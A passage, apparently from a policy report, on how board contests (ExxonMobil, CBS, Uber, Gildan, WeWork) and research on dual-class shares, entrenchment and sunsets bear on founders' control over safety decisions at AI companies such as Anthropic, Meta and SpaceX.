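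The founder share was introduced after Fried and Reiter's paper, and it changes who the likely opponents are. Public investors cannot vote out Anthropic's guardians, so a conflict between the trust and the founders is more likely. The trust would have the stronger legal position, with four directors to the founders' three. OpenAI's directors also had the stronger legal position, but they lost within five days. Anthropic's founders would have the loyalty of staff, seven of the company's most important roles, and 50.1% of any shareholder vote.

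So far there is more evidence that the trust is timid than reckless. It took years to fill its seats and has no public record of opposing management. A trust that never objects poses little of the risk that Fried and Reiter describe, but it also does little to justify the powers Anthropic has given it.

Anthropic's creditors and suppliers could discourage the trust from objecting, even though they have few or no votes. When the company listed, it had about $900.9 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, roughly 11 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published contracts. If the board held back a profitable model for several months, the company could miss those targets and lose money it needs for chips. The trust protects directors from being voted out for that decision,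 but it cannot replace the lost funding.

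## Board contests at ExxonMobil, CBS and Uber

At ExxonMobil in 2021, an investment firm with a tiny stake won three board seats because larger shareholders agreed with it. CBS's independent directors could not win this way in 2018, when they tried to take control away from a shareholder with four-fifths of the votes. Uber in 2017 was between these two cases, because its founder had extra votes and powerful allies but no majority of his own. His investors first forced him to resign, then used a new investment to end the extra votes.

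### How a 0.02% shareholder won three seats at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, an investment firm, announced its formation on December 1, 2020. Six days later it said it would nominate four candidates for ExxonMobil's board, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). It owned about $50 million of ExxonMobil stock, roughly 0.02% of the company. ExxonMobil had no controlling shareholder and its whole board stood for election every year, so a stake that small was enough to start a contest, though Engine No. 1 needed other shareholders' votes to win.

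CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, owned more than $300 million of ExxonMobil stock and endorsed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates on the day they were announced. The Church Commissioners for England, who manage the Church's investments, later backed them too. ExxonMobil warned shareholders against a hedge fund only months old with a "vague plan", and said the candidates lacked the expertise its board needed. It also added three directors of its own choosing in early 2021.

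Engine No. 1 wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a world that burns less oil, but much of its case was financial. ExxonMobil had just lost more than $22 billion in a year. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, sided with Engine No. 1 in May. According to Engine No. 1 (2021), ISS criticised the company's inflexible spending and its shortage of clearly independent directors who knew the industry. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) also suggested that the lack of former oil and gas executives on the board had contributed to investors' discontent.

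The large index fund managers had the most votes. Vanguard owned about 8.2% of ExxonMobil and State Street 5.7%, according to Business Recorder's *BlackRock backs dissident's nominees in rebuke to Exxon*, and BlackRock owned roughly 6%. Together they held about a thousand times as many shares as Engine No. 1. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) reported that BlackRock voted for three of the four candidates and Vanguard for two. BlackRock said ExxonMobil had to do more about the energy transition to protect its long-term value. It also voted to keep Darren Woods, the chief executive, on the board, so it wanted management to be better supervised rather than replaced.

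Two of Engine No. 1's candidates won seats at the annual meeting on May 26, 2021: Gregory Goff, a former refining executive, and Kaisa Hietala, who had run a renewable fuels business. The vote for the remaining seats was so close that it took another week to establish that a third candidate, Alexander Karsner, had also won. The contest had lasted less than six months. Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the contest had cost Engine No. 1 about $12.5 million, a quarter of the value of its stake.

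Such a contest is now a little easier to run. In 2021 each side sent out its own ballot, which made it awkward to vote for candidates from both. Since 2022 federal rules have required each side to list every candidate, so a fund can vote to replace one director without endorsing a whole campaign.

### What changed at ExxonMobil afterwards

Three directors on a board of 12 cannot pass a motion alone, and their effect on ExxonMobil's business is hard to isolate. The investor group Hermes EOS met the company after the contest and relayed, in *ExxonMobil* (2021), the company's account of better dialogue with shareholders and changes in response to their concerns. In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. It remained committed to oil and in October 2023 agreed to buy Pioneer,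 a Texas shale producer, for about $60 billion.

In 2021, shareholders also passed two proposals asking for reports on lobbying, with 55.6% and 63.8% of the vote, according to the preliminary count in Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). But ESG Today's *BlackRock Supports Fewer Climate Resolutions at Exxon, Chevron* (2022) reported that BlackRock expected to back a smaller proportion of environmental and social proposals, citing its clients' financial interests. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy supplies more urgent.

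ExxonMobil then became more aggressive toward shareholders who filed proposals. In January 2024 it sued two of them, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a climate proposal, and it continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. Majority Action (2024), an advocacy group, complained that ExxonMobil had also criticised investors by name in that year's proxy statement. CalPERS, the Californian pension fund that later objected to SpaceX's rules, voted against every ExxonMobil director over the lawsuit. The directors were all still elected because they ran unopposed.

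In September 2025 ExxonMobil invited individual investors to have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. City of Hollywood (2025), a shareholder lawsuit against the programme, alleges that it is the latest step in an effort to suppress dissent. A proposal published by PRI welcomes higher turnout among small investors but objects that the programme's only automatic option is to vote with the board. Individual investors often don't vote, so a large block of automatic votes for the board would make it harder for a challenger to win another contest like Engine No. 1's.

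The ExxonMobil contest is encouraging for shareholders worried about AI safety only if their company's votes are dispersed. They could not win a similar contest at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Where votes are dispersed, they would still need to persuade index funds that poor safety threatens the company's value, which is harder when the share price is rising than it was at ExxonMobil after a record loss.

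### CBS's directors try to dilute their controller

Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only 10.3% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, a media company she also controlled. CBS set up a committee of five independent directors to consider the deal, and on May 13, 2018, they decided that the merger would benefit National Amusements but not CBS's other shareholders.

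The committee expected Redstone to replace directors and push the merger through. She had removed the chief executive and replaced several directors at Viacom two years earlier. The committee responded with a dividend paid in shares instead of cash. CBS had voting Class A shares and non-voting Class B shares, and every holder of either class would receive new Class A shares in proportion to their total stake. Nobody's ownership would change, but National Amusements' share of the votes would fall to about 17%.

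The arithmetic works because National Amusements would receive only 10.3% of the new shares. If *w* is the fraction of all votes still carried by the old Class A shares after the dividend, then

79.6*w* + 10.3(1 − *w*) = 17, which gives *w* = 6.7/69.3 ≈ 0.097.

The new shares would therefore carry about nine-tenths of the votes, and public shareholders would own most of them.

On May 14 CBS and the five directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would stop Redstone from interfering until the board had voted on the dividend three days later. About an hour before the hearing on May 16, National Amusements told the court that it had rewritten CBS's bylaws by written consent, which did not require a shareholder meeting. A dividend now needed approval from 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. CBS had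 14 directors, so 13 would have to agree to the dividend, and National Amusements had chosen three of the 14, enough to block it.

### Why the court let the controller act first

The court refused to restrain Redstone. Bouchard (2018), in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, took the facts mostly from the directors' complaint and considered three questions:

- **Did the directors have a plausible claim?** They did. CBS had told investors since 2005 that it would have an independent board despite its controlling shareholder. The directors alleged that Redstone had undermined this by seeking replacements for the chief executive and discouraging a potential buyer.
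- **Would refusing the order cause harm that no court could later repair?** It would not. A court could strike down the new bylaw, reverse the improper removal of directors or provide a remedy for an unfair merger.
- **Which side would suffer more from the decision?** The balance favoured Redstone, because earlier rulings let a controller act in advance to protect her control, subject to later review.

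In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the same court had criticised a board for secretly planning to dilute its controller, who was entitled to a chance to stop the plan by replacing the directors. Under these rulings, directors who warn the controller will probably lose their chance to act, but if they conceal their plan, a court may cancel it.

Another line of cases suggests that directors may dilute a controller who is about to exploit the other shareholders. Cleary Gottlieb's *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute* (2018) treats the CBS decision as resolving the tension between the two lines. Bouchard was more cautious. He wrote that the case was too urgent for him to consider the point further. He left open the possibility of restraining a controller in truly extraordinary circumstances, although nobody had shown him a case where a court had done so.

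CBS's share price was down about 4% shortly after the ruling, according to RBR's *CBS Shares Slide As Redstone Wins First Court Fight*. Investors apparently thought the company was worth more without a controller. The board met that evening and approved the dividend anyway, on the condition that the courts upheld it.

They never decided whether it was valid. The two sides settled on September 9, 2018, the day CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. CBS cancelled the dividend, National Amusements withdrew its bylaw, and six new directors joined the board. National Amusements promised not to propose a merger with Viacom for two years. The companies' boards negotiated one themselves, and it closed in December 2019. Redstone kept her votes and became chair of the combined company.

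### What directors could do about an unsafe model

The CBS directors delayed the merger by about a year and a half, a long time to delay an AI model. But they were resisting a transaction that needed board approval. If a controller who is also chief executive wants to release a model quickly, the directors may have only days to object, and he can replace them within those days if the charter allows written consent, as it does at Meta and SpaceX. Alphabet's directors would have longer, because its founders would need a shareholder meeting to replace them.

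Irreparable harm would be easier to show in a safety dispute than in the CBS case, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public, whereas a court can award shareholders damages for a bad merger. But wrongdoing would be harder to show. Redstone controlled both companies in the proposed merger, while a founder who sincerely believes his model is safe may have no conflict of interest.

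Directors would have a better case if the company had made specific promises. Bouchard found the claim plausible partly because CBS had repeatedly given assurances that its board was independent. If an AI company told investors that an independent committee would approve every major release, its directors could make a similar argument against a controller who tried to dismiss the committee.

The dividend would rarely work at the AI companies. Many dual-class charters require any stock dividend to be paid to each class in its own shares, which leaves the founder's percentage of the votes unchanged. A dividend of ordinary shares would not end Elon Musk's control of SpaceX's board or the Anthropic founders' majority, because neither depends on how many ordinary shares exist.

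### How Uber's investors removed its founder

Travis Kalanick ran the ride-hailing company Uber from 2010 and held about 16% of its votes with 10% of its stock, but he had more power over the board than his share of the votes gave him. In 2016 Uber's shareholders agreed to expand the board from eight voting directors to 11 and let Kalanick fill the three new seats. He also held the chief executive's seat, and the holders of a majority of the Class B shares, which had extra votes, chose four more directors. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested in Uber in 2011, alleges in its *Verified Complaint* (2017) that Kalanick and his allies controlled that majority at the time. If so, they could fill eight of the 11 seats.

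A series of scandals cost Kalanick much of his support. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber. The same month Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In March the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to evade enforcement by showing officials a fake version of its app. Lawyers hired to investigate the company's culture interviewed more than 200 people. Their first recommendation, issued in June, was to review Kalanick's responsibilities. Uber fired more than 20 employees, and Kalanick took a leave of absence.

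On June 20, two Benchmark partners flew to Chicago and handed Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a letter from five investors. The investors asked for his immediate resignation, independent directors in two of the three seats he controlled, a proper search for a successor, and an experienced finance chief. They held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the stock, according to Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019). Kalanick argued with the two partners for hours and resigned that night.

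The investors did not have enough votes to remove Kalanick. They also needed the co-founder Garrett Camp and an early executive, Ryan Graves, according to an Axios report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2017). Their leverage came partly from the threat of a public fight. Benchmark later said it had refrained from joining other large shareholders in a public campaign against Kalanick because of the commitments he made when he resigned. Kalanick, whose mother had recently died, said he had stepped aside to keep another fight from distracting the company.

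Two days after resigning as chief executive, Travis Kalanick appointed himself to one of the three board seats he controlled. He then declined to sign an agreement limiting whom he could choose for the other two. On August 10 Benchmark sued him for fraud, alleging that he had concealed Uber's problems when he asked for the seats. His lawyers replied that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion.

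Korosec (2017) reported in *Lawsuit Against Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Heads to Arbitration* that a Delaware judge sent the suit to arbitration on August 30 because the agreement about the seats contained an arbitration clause. The judge paused the suit instead of dismissing it, in case shareholders outside that agreement wanted to sue. Meanwhile, without consulting the board, Kalanick filled the two empty seats with Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox, and John Thain, a former chief executive of Merrill Lynch.

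### The investment that ended Uber's extra votes

An investment deal settled the dispute. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and its early investors wanted to sell some of their shares. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, offered to lead a deal that would put money into Uber and buy shares from those investors, and the board tied it to changes in Uber's governance. On October 3, 2017, all 11 directors, including Kalanick, voted to give every share one vote once the deal closed. His share of the votes would fall from 16% to 11%, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony After Board Limits The Power Of Its Former*.

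In return, Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit if the deal and the reforms went through, and the board abandoned a proposal to bar Kalanick from ever returning as chief executive or chair. Instead, any new chief executive would need approval from two-thirds of the directors until Uber listed its shares. The board would grow to 17 seats, so the three Kalanick had filled would matter less.

The deal closed in January 2018, seven months after his resignation. SoftBank's group put $1.25 billion into Uber and bought about $8 billion of existing shares at a discount, according to *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group* (Newcomer, 2018). The sellers paid for part of the settlement by accepting the lower price. Some holders of extra votes objected, and two called the loss of their voting power "unfair and illegal", but the change stood. Uber went public in 2019 with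 one vote per share.

Fowler's account of working at Uber had started the crisis. Within days of Kalanick's resignation, however, more than 1,000 employees, nearly a tenth of the workforce, asked the board to bring him back in an operational role, according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. They failed, partly because his main investors wanted him gone. At OpenAI six years later, nearly all the staff and the largest investor wanted Sam Altman back, and the board agreed to reinstate him.

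### A meeting that shareholders called at Gildan

Demanding a special meeting can force change before shareholders vote. In December 2023 the board of Gildan, a Canadian clothing manufacturer, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Glenn Chamandy. Canadian law lets holders of 5% of a company's voting shares demand a meeting. Browning West, an investment firm with a stake of about 5%, did so in January 2024, proposing to replace eight directors and bring Chamandy back.

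Gildan's board scheduled the vote for its annual meeting on May 28. Other large shareholders publicly supported Browning West, and the whole board resigned five days before the meeting. Browning West's candidates took over and reinstated Chamandy.

The low threshold let one investor start the process within weeks, but the board still delayed the vote for more than four months. A founder with a majority of the votes could defeat the motion. Gildan's shareholders used their right to call a meeting to bring back a chief executive whom the directors had dismissed, so making meetings easy to call will not always strengthen a cautious board.

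### Which methods work against a founder's majority

| Contest | Right or pressure used | Time taken | Main cost | Against a founder majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | Nominating rival directors | Under 6 months | About $12.5 million | Fails |
| Gildan | Calling a shareholder meeting | Over 4 months | Holding a 5% stake | Fails |
| CBS | Board's power to issue voting shares | 4 months to a settlement | A lawsuit and changes to the board | Delayed the controller but did not remove her |
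| Uber, resignation | A letter from holders of 40% of the votes | One day, after 4 months of scandal | Little, beyond the risk of a public fight | Works only if the founder gives in |
| Uber, extra votes | Conditions on a new investment | 7 months | Existing shares sold at a discount | Can work if the company needs money |

Pressure from investors can force out even a founder who holds a majority of the votes, as it did at the office rental company WeWork. In September 2019, Adam Neumann had enough votes to dismiss WeWork's entire board. But the company was running out of cash, and it called off its stock market listing after investors refused to buy shares at anything near the price he wanted. Neumann resigned as chief executive that month and gave up his majority, and SoftBank took control in a rescue in October. Removing him was expensive, as SoftBank offered to buy nearly $1 billion of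 his shares and pay him a $185 million consulting fee.

Investors could put similar pressure on an AI company that cannot pay for its own computing power, but their leverage varies by company. Meta's profits let Zuckerberg finance a great deal without asking investors for money. SpaceX's investors had the most leverage before it went public, and the company can now try to raise more money by selling non-voting shares.

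Investors also use capital to push a company toward whatever they want. Uber's investors wanted an end to the scandals, which threatened the value of a future listing. An AI company's investors may be more worried about falling behind competitors. Google has the right to tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which reward growth rather than caution. Investors would push a company toward safety only if they cared enough to make it a condition of their funding and to withhold the money if the founder refused.

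Employees who are hard to replace, such as AI researchers, have a similar kind of power. A founder who can dismiss directors with a signature still cannot make researchers stay. Researchers have the most influence if they threaten to leave together before a release, but many of them own shares that would lose value if the company delayed it.

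## What research finds about entrenchment

Fights like those at CBS and Uber show how founders can keep or lose control, but not how often unchecked control does damage. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing hundreds of companies. Most of these researchers look for losses to public shareholders and for entrenchment, which means that directors or managers are protected from removal however they perform, while far fewer measure safety.

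### Do extra votes keep chief executives in office?

In their September 2026 paper, Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 operating companies that listed in the US between 2000 and 2025. The share of listings with unequal voting rights began to rise around 2010, going from about 10% to 35%, and technology companies drove much of the later growth. Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with unequal votes, but in 2025 those with unequal votes made up about 95% of the value of all technology listings.

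If extra votes entrench chief executives, those at dual-class companies should stay longer. This is hard to check because many are still in office and others drop out of the data when their company is bought. Among chief executives who had left, those at dual-class companies lasted 3.95 years after the listing and the others 4.66 years. But dual-class listings are mostly recent, so their longest-serving chief executives have yet to leave. When Adams and Ferreira looked only at companies that listed by 2015, chief executives at dual-class companies had lasted longer than the others.

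They then used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts the years served so far by people still in office. Over the first ten years after listing, a chief executive could expect to spend 6.24 years in the job at a dual-class company and 6.53 years at other companies, a difference that was not statistically significant. For founders, the difference was about seven weeks. Founders outlasted other chief executives by about a year, so the method can detect a difference of that size.

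Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), whose study Adams and Ferreira review, followed 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital and matched each with two single-class ones. At the dual-class companies, the typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing, compared with 4.4 years at the single-class ones. Takeovers explain the whole gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones, while chief executives resigned or lost their jobs for other reasons at nearly the same rate, about 7% a year. Extra votes seem to protect a founder from a takeover more than from the founder's own board.

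Tenure is an incomplete measure of entrenchment, however. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet but kept control of the company, so a study of tenure would count Page's exit as an ordinary change of chief executive. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) used a broader measure that also counted founders who remained only as directors. Among founders who held a top job at listing, 87.8% of those at dual-class companies still had a leadership role eight years later, compared with 76.2% at similar single-class companies.

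### Votes, ownership and company value

Most studies of dual-class shares look at how much investors will pay for the company. They usually measure this with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Many were family or media businesses. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Because the two figures differed, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. In their simplest estimates, companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when they held more of the votes.

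The finding that unequal votes lower a company's value is fragile, because companies choose their share structure and low value might lead them to choose unequal votes. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with facts that might predict a company's share structure without affecting its value, such as whether it was named after a person. In the corrected estimates, the effect of votes nearly disappeared, but the effect of ownership mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction works, because a company named after its founder is often run by the founder's family, which could affect its value.

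If public shareholders lose mainly because the controller owns too little of the company, a rule requiring controllers to keep a minimum stake would help them more than a limit on votes per share.

Share returns are also hard to interpret. Reuters cites a 2024 study in which dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies, outperformed the index's other companies over five and ten years. But investors who pay less for shares with weaker voting rights can earn more on them later, even if the company is no better run. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that public shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in non-family companies whose shares carry equal votes. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will take advantage of other shareholders.

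Adams and Ferreira call the evidence on how extra votes affect company value inconclusive, because results vary with the sample, the measure of control and the companies chosen for comparison. Few studies convincingly separate the effect of extra votes from the effects of other traits of the companies that adopt them.

### What controllers do with the money

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked at particular decisions instead of overall value. For each company they divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. Their main sample covered 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, with an average ratio of 2.2. They then estimated what happens when the ratio rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies and here about 1.5 to 2 points:

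- An extra dollar of cash in the company was worth 8 cents less to public shareholders, who presumably expected insiders to waste some of it.
- The chief executive earned about $1.05 million more a year. Average pay in the sample was $3.5 million.
- When the company announced an acquisition, its share price did about one percentage point worse over five days.

The cash result is statistically weaker than the other two. All three may also reflect low ownership more than high voting power, since either raises the ratio.

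Masulis and colleagues also tested whether managers withdraw acquisitions that investors dislike. Among the quarter of acquisitions with the worst market reactions, they estimated the chance of withdrawal at 9.3% where insiders' ratio was low and 0.6% where it was high. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample included only 24 withdrawn deals. Even so, this result is the most relevant to safety because it concerns whether a controller changes course after a warning. But a founder might respond differently to a failed safety test than to a falling share price.

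### Young companies and old ones

Some of the disagreement between studies disappears when they account for company age. Cremers and colleagues studied 695 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. In a simple comparison, these companies were worth less than single-class companies at every age. But dual-class companies tended to be larger and older when they listed, and were often in different industries.

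To make a fairer comparison, they paired 563 of the dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them. Each partner had between half and twice the assets of its dual-class company and, where there was a choice, the closest profitability. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 and their partners 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium then shrank, and from about the seventh year the dual-class companies were worth less than their partners. In some checks, this discount appeared only after nine years.

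The early premium came mainly from companies run by founders aged 49 or younger. The later discount was larger where the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership had widened. According to Adams and Ferreira, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, while the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points.

Kim and Michaely (2018), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, studied about 900 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Those listed for less than 12 years were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but dual-class companies lost more value as they aged. Their profit margins and output per worker also declined more, and their patent filings fell by an extra 27%.

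Investors' reactions to changes in voting rights support the same conclusion. When young companies announced that they would introduce supervoting shares, their share prices rose about 3.5% relative to the market. Mature companies' share prices did 4.6 percentage points worse on the same news. Share prices rose 4.4% at mature companies that abolished unequal votes.

Belgium's parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934, a rare case of a government changing the rules. Dual-class companies had made up half the value of the Belgian stock market in 1930. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had introduced unequal votes later, but fell slightly at those that had started with them. Adams and Ferreira caution that the statistical tests do not account for all these companies reacting to the same event, and that adopting unequal votes late is not quite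 the same as being an old company.

### Why founders with control are hard to compare

Founders can demand extra votes only if investors want the shares badly enough to agree. Companies in that position already have high valuations, so the early premium may be a cause of founder control rather than a result. Enthusiasm for a popular company also tends to fade, which would lower its value over the following years regardless of its voting rules. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and note that founder control could also affect value.

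Dhruv Aggarwal, Ofer Eldar and colleagues (2022) studied nearly 6,000 US listings and found evidence of founders' bargaining power. Dual-class companies controlled by founders rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders were more likely to get control when private investors had plenty of money to invest, since a founder who can raise money privately can refuse to list on bad terms. Laura Field and Michelle Lowry (2022) found that mutual funds were less willing to vote for directors of newly listed dual-class companies. They concluded, more critically, that powerful founders use the structure to escape discipline.

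Researchers can match companies by size and industry but not by their founders' talent or motives for wanting control, so this problem remains. Kim and Michaely partly address it by pairing companies that had similar valuations at listing. The dual-class companies in those pairs still lost more value as they aged, so high initial valuations alone do not explain the decline.

The problem would be worse in a study of AI safety, because one founder might want control to hold back a dangerous model and another might want it to release such a model over the board's objections. Researchers could learn little about either founder from an average of the two.

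### The case against permanent control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder's control may be worth having when a company goes public. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), they argue that the benefits shrink as the founder's original idea succeeds or becomes outdated and the company needs different skills. They also argue that the costs grow, because founders usually sell shares over time while keeping voting control. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled Viacom and CBS in his nineties during a court fight over his mental capacity.

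Their second paper, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), is about controllers who own very little of the company. A short calculation shows the danger. Suppose a decision gives the controller a personal benefit worth *B* but costs the company *C*, and the controller owns a fraction *a* of the shares. The controller comes out ahead if

*B* > *aC*, which means *C* < *B*/*a*.

A controller with half the shares would accept a company loss of up to $200 million for a personal benefit worth $100 million. With 10% of the shares the limit is $1 billion, and with 3% it is about $3.3 billion. The benefit could be nonfinancial, such as the prestige of releasing the most capable AI model before a competitor does.

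For the same reason, controllers rarely give up extra votes voluntarily. If control is worth $1 billion to a founder with a 10% stake, equal votes would have to add more than $10 billion to the company's value for the founder to gain. Cremers and colleagues found that only about a fifth of dual-class companies moved to equal votes within ten years of listing.

Defenders of founder control reply that some projects look like failures for years before they succeed. Adams and Ferreira describe a theoretical model by Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao (2012), in which a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that disappoints at first. If all shares carry equal votes, disappointing early results can lead to a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Extra votes remove that pressure, but they also let an untalented founder put in little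 effort. The model therefore supports extra votes for founders with strong reputations in industries where long projects are most valuable.

AI development arguably fits that description, but a founder's good reputation when the company goes public is weak evidence about their judgment 20 years later. Both sides accept that founder control can help a young company. They disagree mainly about who should decide when it has stopped helping, a decision that a permanent structure leaves to the founder.

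Adams and Ferreira raise a different objection to limits on unequal voting rights. Founders who cannot keep control may raise less money from the public. An AI company that stayed private for this reason would also publish less about its finances and its board.

### How sunsets work in practice

A time-based sunset ends special voting rights a set number of years after the company goes public. An event-based sunset ends them when a specified event occurs, such as the founder's death, the sale of supervoting shares or a fall in the founder's stake below a set level.

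Kim and Michaely examined 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015. About two-thirds had some type of sunset, but most of these depended on insiders' decisions to sell.

| What triggers the sunset | Companies | What had happened by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders transfer their shares, or their stake falls below a set level | 224 | 37 moved to equal votes, 8 of them because of the sunset |
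| A set number of years passes | About 24 | The date had passed at 17, of which 12 moved to equal votes, 9 because of the sunset |

By this definition Meta has a sunset, but Mark Zuckerberg can avoid it indefinitely by keeping enough of his shares. Google's rule that ends a founder's extra votes after his death is stronger, but it could take decades to apply.

Some evidence suggests that sunsets help shareholders. Kim and Michaely found that the average dual-class company's q fell by 0.55 after its fifth year, while companies that moved to equal votes because of a sunset avoided the drop. But the second group was very small, and a founder who agrees to a deadline may run a better company in other ways.

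Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, control would end on a fixed date unless shareholders unconnected to the controller voted to extend it. The findings of Cremers and colleagues support holding that vote about seven years after listing. Kim and Michaely suggest repeating the vote, perhaps every seven years, so that shareholders could keep a founder who was still doing well.

The founders' special votes at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic have no fixed end date. If Meta's had been due to expire in 2026, an extension would probably have failed, since about 85% of outside shareholders' votes that year supported equal voting rights. Ending them would not necessarily have improved safety, because the same shareholders gave little support to proposals on child safety and AI data.

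### Classified boards, special meetings and protest votes

Other research covers companies without a controller, where shareholders' rights to replace directors have more effect. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell gave companies one point for each of six protections:

- a classified board;
- limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws;
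- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger;
- a similar requirement for changes to the charter;
- a poison pill, which makes a hostile takeover very expensive by letting other shareholders buy new shares cheaply; and
- golden parachutes, which are payments to executives after a takeover.

Companies with more points on this entrenchment index had lower values, and their shares returned less during the 1990s. Another 18 provisions, including limits on special meetings and written consent, showed no such link. The rights to call special meetings and act by written consent could still be crucial in a rare crisis without visibly affecting average value, because most companies never face an attempt to remove directors between annual meetings.

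Critics object that badly performing companies may adopt protections because they fear a takeover, in which case the protections did not cause the poor performance. Counting protections is also a crude measure, because a board can adopt a poison pill overnight, so a company without one is hardly more exposed to a takeover than a company with one. Bebchuk and Cohen reported in a later paper with Charles Wang that the link between protections and share returns had disappeared after 2000. They suggested that investors had learned to account for weak governance when pricing shares.

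The evidence on classified boards is just as divided. Bebchuk and Cohen found in 2005 that companies with classified boards were worth less. In 2017 Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time and found that value tended to rise after a company adopted a classified board, especially at companies that did a lot of research. A year later, Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant effect on average. Company age may explain part of the disagreement. Cremers and colleagues report that Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021) found takeover defences such as classified boards were associated with higher value in the first four years after listing and lower value later.

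Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Gine and Maria Guadalupe (2012) compared shareholder proposals on governance that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Whether a proposal gets 49% or 51% is largely luck, so the two groups of companies should be alike in other respects. Share prices rose about 1.3% more on the day of the vote when the proposal passed. Investors evidently valued stronger shareholder rights, at least at companies where they could win a vote.

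Protest votes can have consequences even when a director has no opponent. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Reena Aggarwal, Sandeep Dahiya and Nagpurnanand Prabhala, 2019) found that directors who faced more opposition were more likely to leave the board. Those who stayed often moved to less important roles, and they received fewer opportunities at other companies.

Opposition from outside shareholders could hurt a director's reputation even at a controlled company, because other companies choose their own directors. John Elkann kept his seat at Meta with 82.7% of the total vote, although more than half of the outside votes went against him. A board considering him for another seat might see only the total. Publishing results by share class, as some Meta shareholders requested, would therefore put more pressure on directors without changing who wins.

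### Injuries, pollution and earnings targets

Share value is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out harm that the company does not pay for. If a product adds $10 billion to a company's value and does $50 billion of damage to other people, the product counts as a success in a study of Tobin's q unless the victims can recover their losses.

Research on workplace injuries supports part of the case for insulating managers from investors. Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel (2017) found that US injury rates were higher when companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts than when they missed or comfortably beat them. In the periods with higher injury rates, employees had heavier workloads and companies cut discretionary spending, which suggests managers put workers at risk to reach the target. An AI company under similar pressure might shorten its safety testing to release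 a model before the end of a quarter.

Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates at US workplaces fell substantially after private equity firms bought listed companies. One possible reason is that the new owners no longer had to meet stock market investors' expectations every quarter. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) found that independent private companies polluted less and were less likely to incur environmental penalties than listed ones. But private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed ones, so being private is not enough by itself to improve a company's environmental record.

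These studies compare types of owner, not dual-class companies with single-class ones. A private equity firm usually owns most of the company it controls, so it bears most of the loss from an accident. A founder who controls the votes with 13% of the shares is just as free from investor pressure but bears much less of the loss. Injuries and pollution are also common enough to count across thousands of sites, while the AI accidents that worry regulators most are rare or have never happened. Statistical research can show that pressure for earnings makes managers cut corners, but it cannot yet estimate how voting rights affect the chance of an AI disaster.

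### Foundations as owners

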